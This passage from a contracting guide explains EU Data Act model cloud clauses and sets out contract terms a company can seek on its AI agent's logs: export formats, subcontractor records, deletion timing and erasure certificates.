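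### Terms to agree before signing

The Data Act leaves much of the detail to the contract, and companies outside the EU may have only the contract to rely on. The Commission has produced non-binding standard clauses for cloud contracts. It approved a draft recommendation in November 2025 (European Commission's *Approval of the draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025)), and a Commission page, *Innovative technologies and data contracts*, now lists the recommendation as available, with translations.

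The law firm Taylor Wessing analysed the version of the clauses written by the Commission's expert group and describes two kinds of exit. In one, the vendor carries out a detailed plan that covers the sequence, timing and testing, and the customer can request help to check that the plan works. In the other, the customer uses automated tools, with documentation and support from the vendor. Taylor Wessing considers the clauses favourable to customers and expects vendors to resist them. It also notes that they leave the calculation of switching charges blank and don't address how much a vendor may charge for ending a fixed-term contract early.

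For an agent, the company should add terms on its records:

- The company may copy, keep and disclose every log entry about its agent, both during the contract and afterwards. A clause that says only that the company "owns" the logs is of little use if the vendor decides when to hand them over, or if the company can't show them to an investigator or its next vendor.
- Exports come in an open format with times in UTC, run and call numbers, a description of every field, and the versions of the model and rules. The company can request a test export twice a year.
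- For 13 months after the contract ends, the period for which the company keeps its main log, a named contact answers questions about the export at a price agreed in advance. Under the Data Act, vendors can charge for agreed help that goes beyond their switching duties, and explaining an old rule might count as such help.
- The vendor lists its subcontractors, including the model provider and any hosting or logging service, with what each one keeps and for how long. It must obtain their records for an investigation and have them delete their copies at the end. The expert group's clauses include a register of current and past subcontractor lists, which would help the company trace records from an earlier year.
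- The vendor deletes nothing until the company has confirmed in writing that its export passed the test, except where the law requires earlier deletion.

The last term needs a deadline, because a company that never did the testing would otherwise leave its customers' messages with a former vendor indefinitely. Sixty days after the final export should be enough for a log of this size.

The Data Act requires the contract to guarantee erasure but doesn't mention a certificate, so the company should ask for one. The certificate should name the systems and subcontractors involved, the date of deletion, and anything the vendor has kept and why, such as records under a legal hold. If the vendor keeps backups for 90 days, the certificate should give the date the last one expires. A certificate is only the vendor's word, but a specific one gives the company something to rely on if the data turns up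 later.
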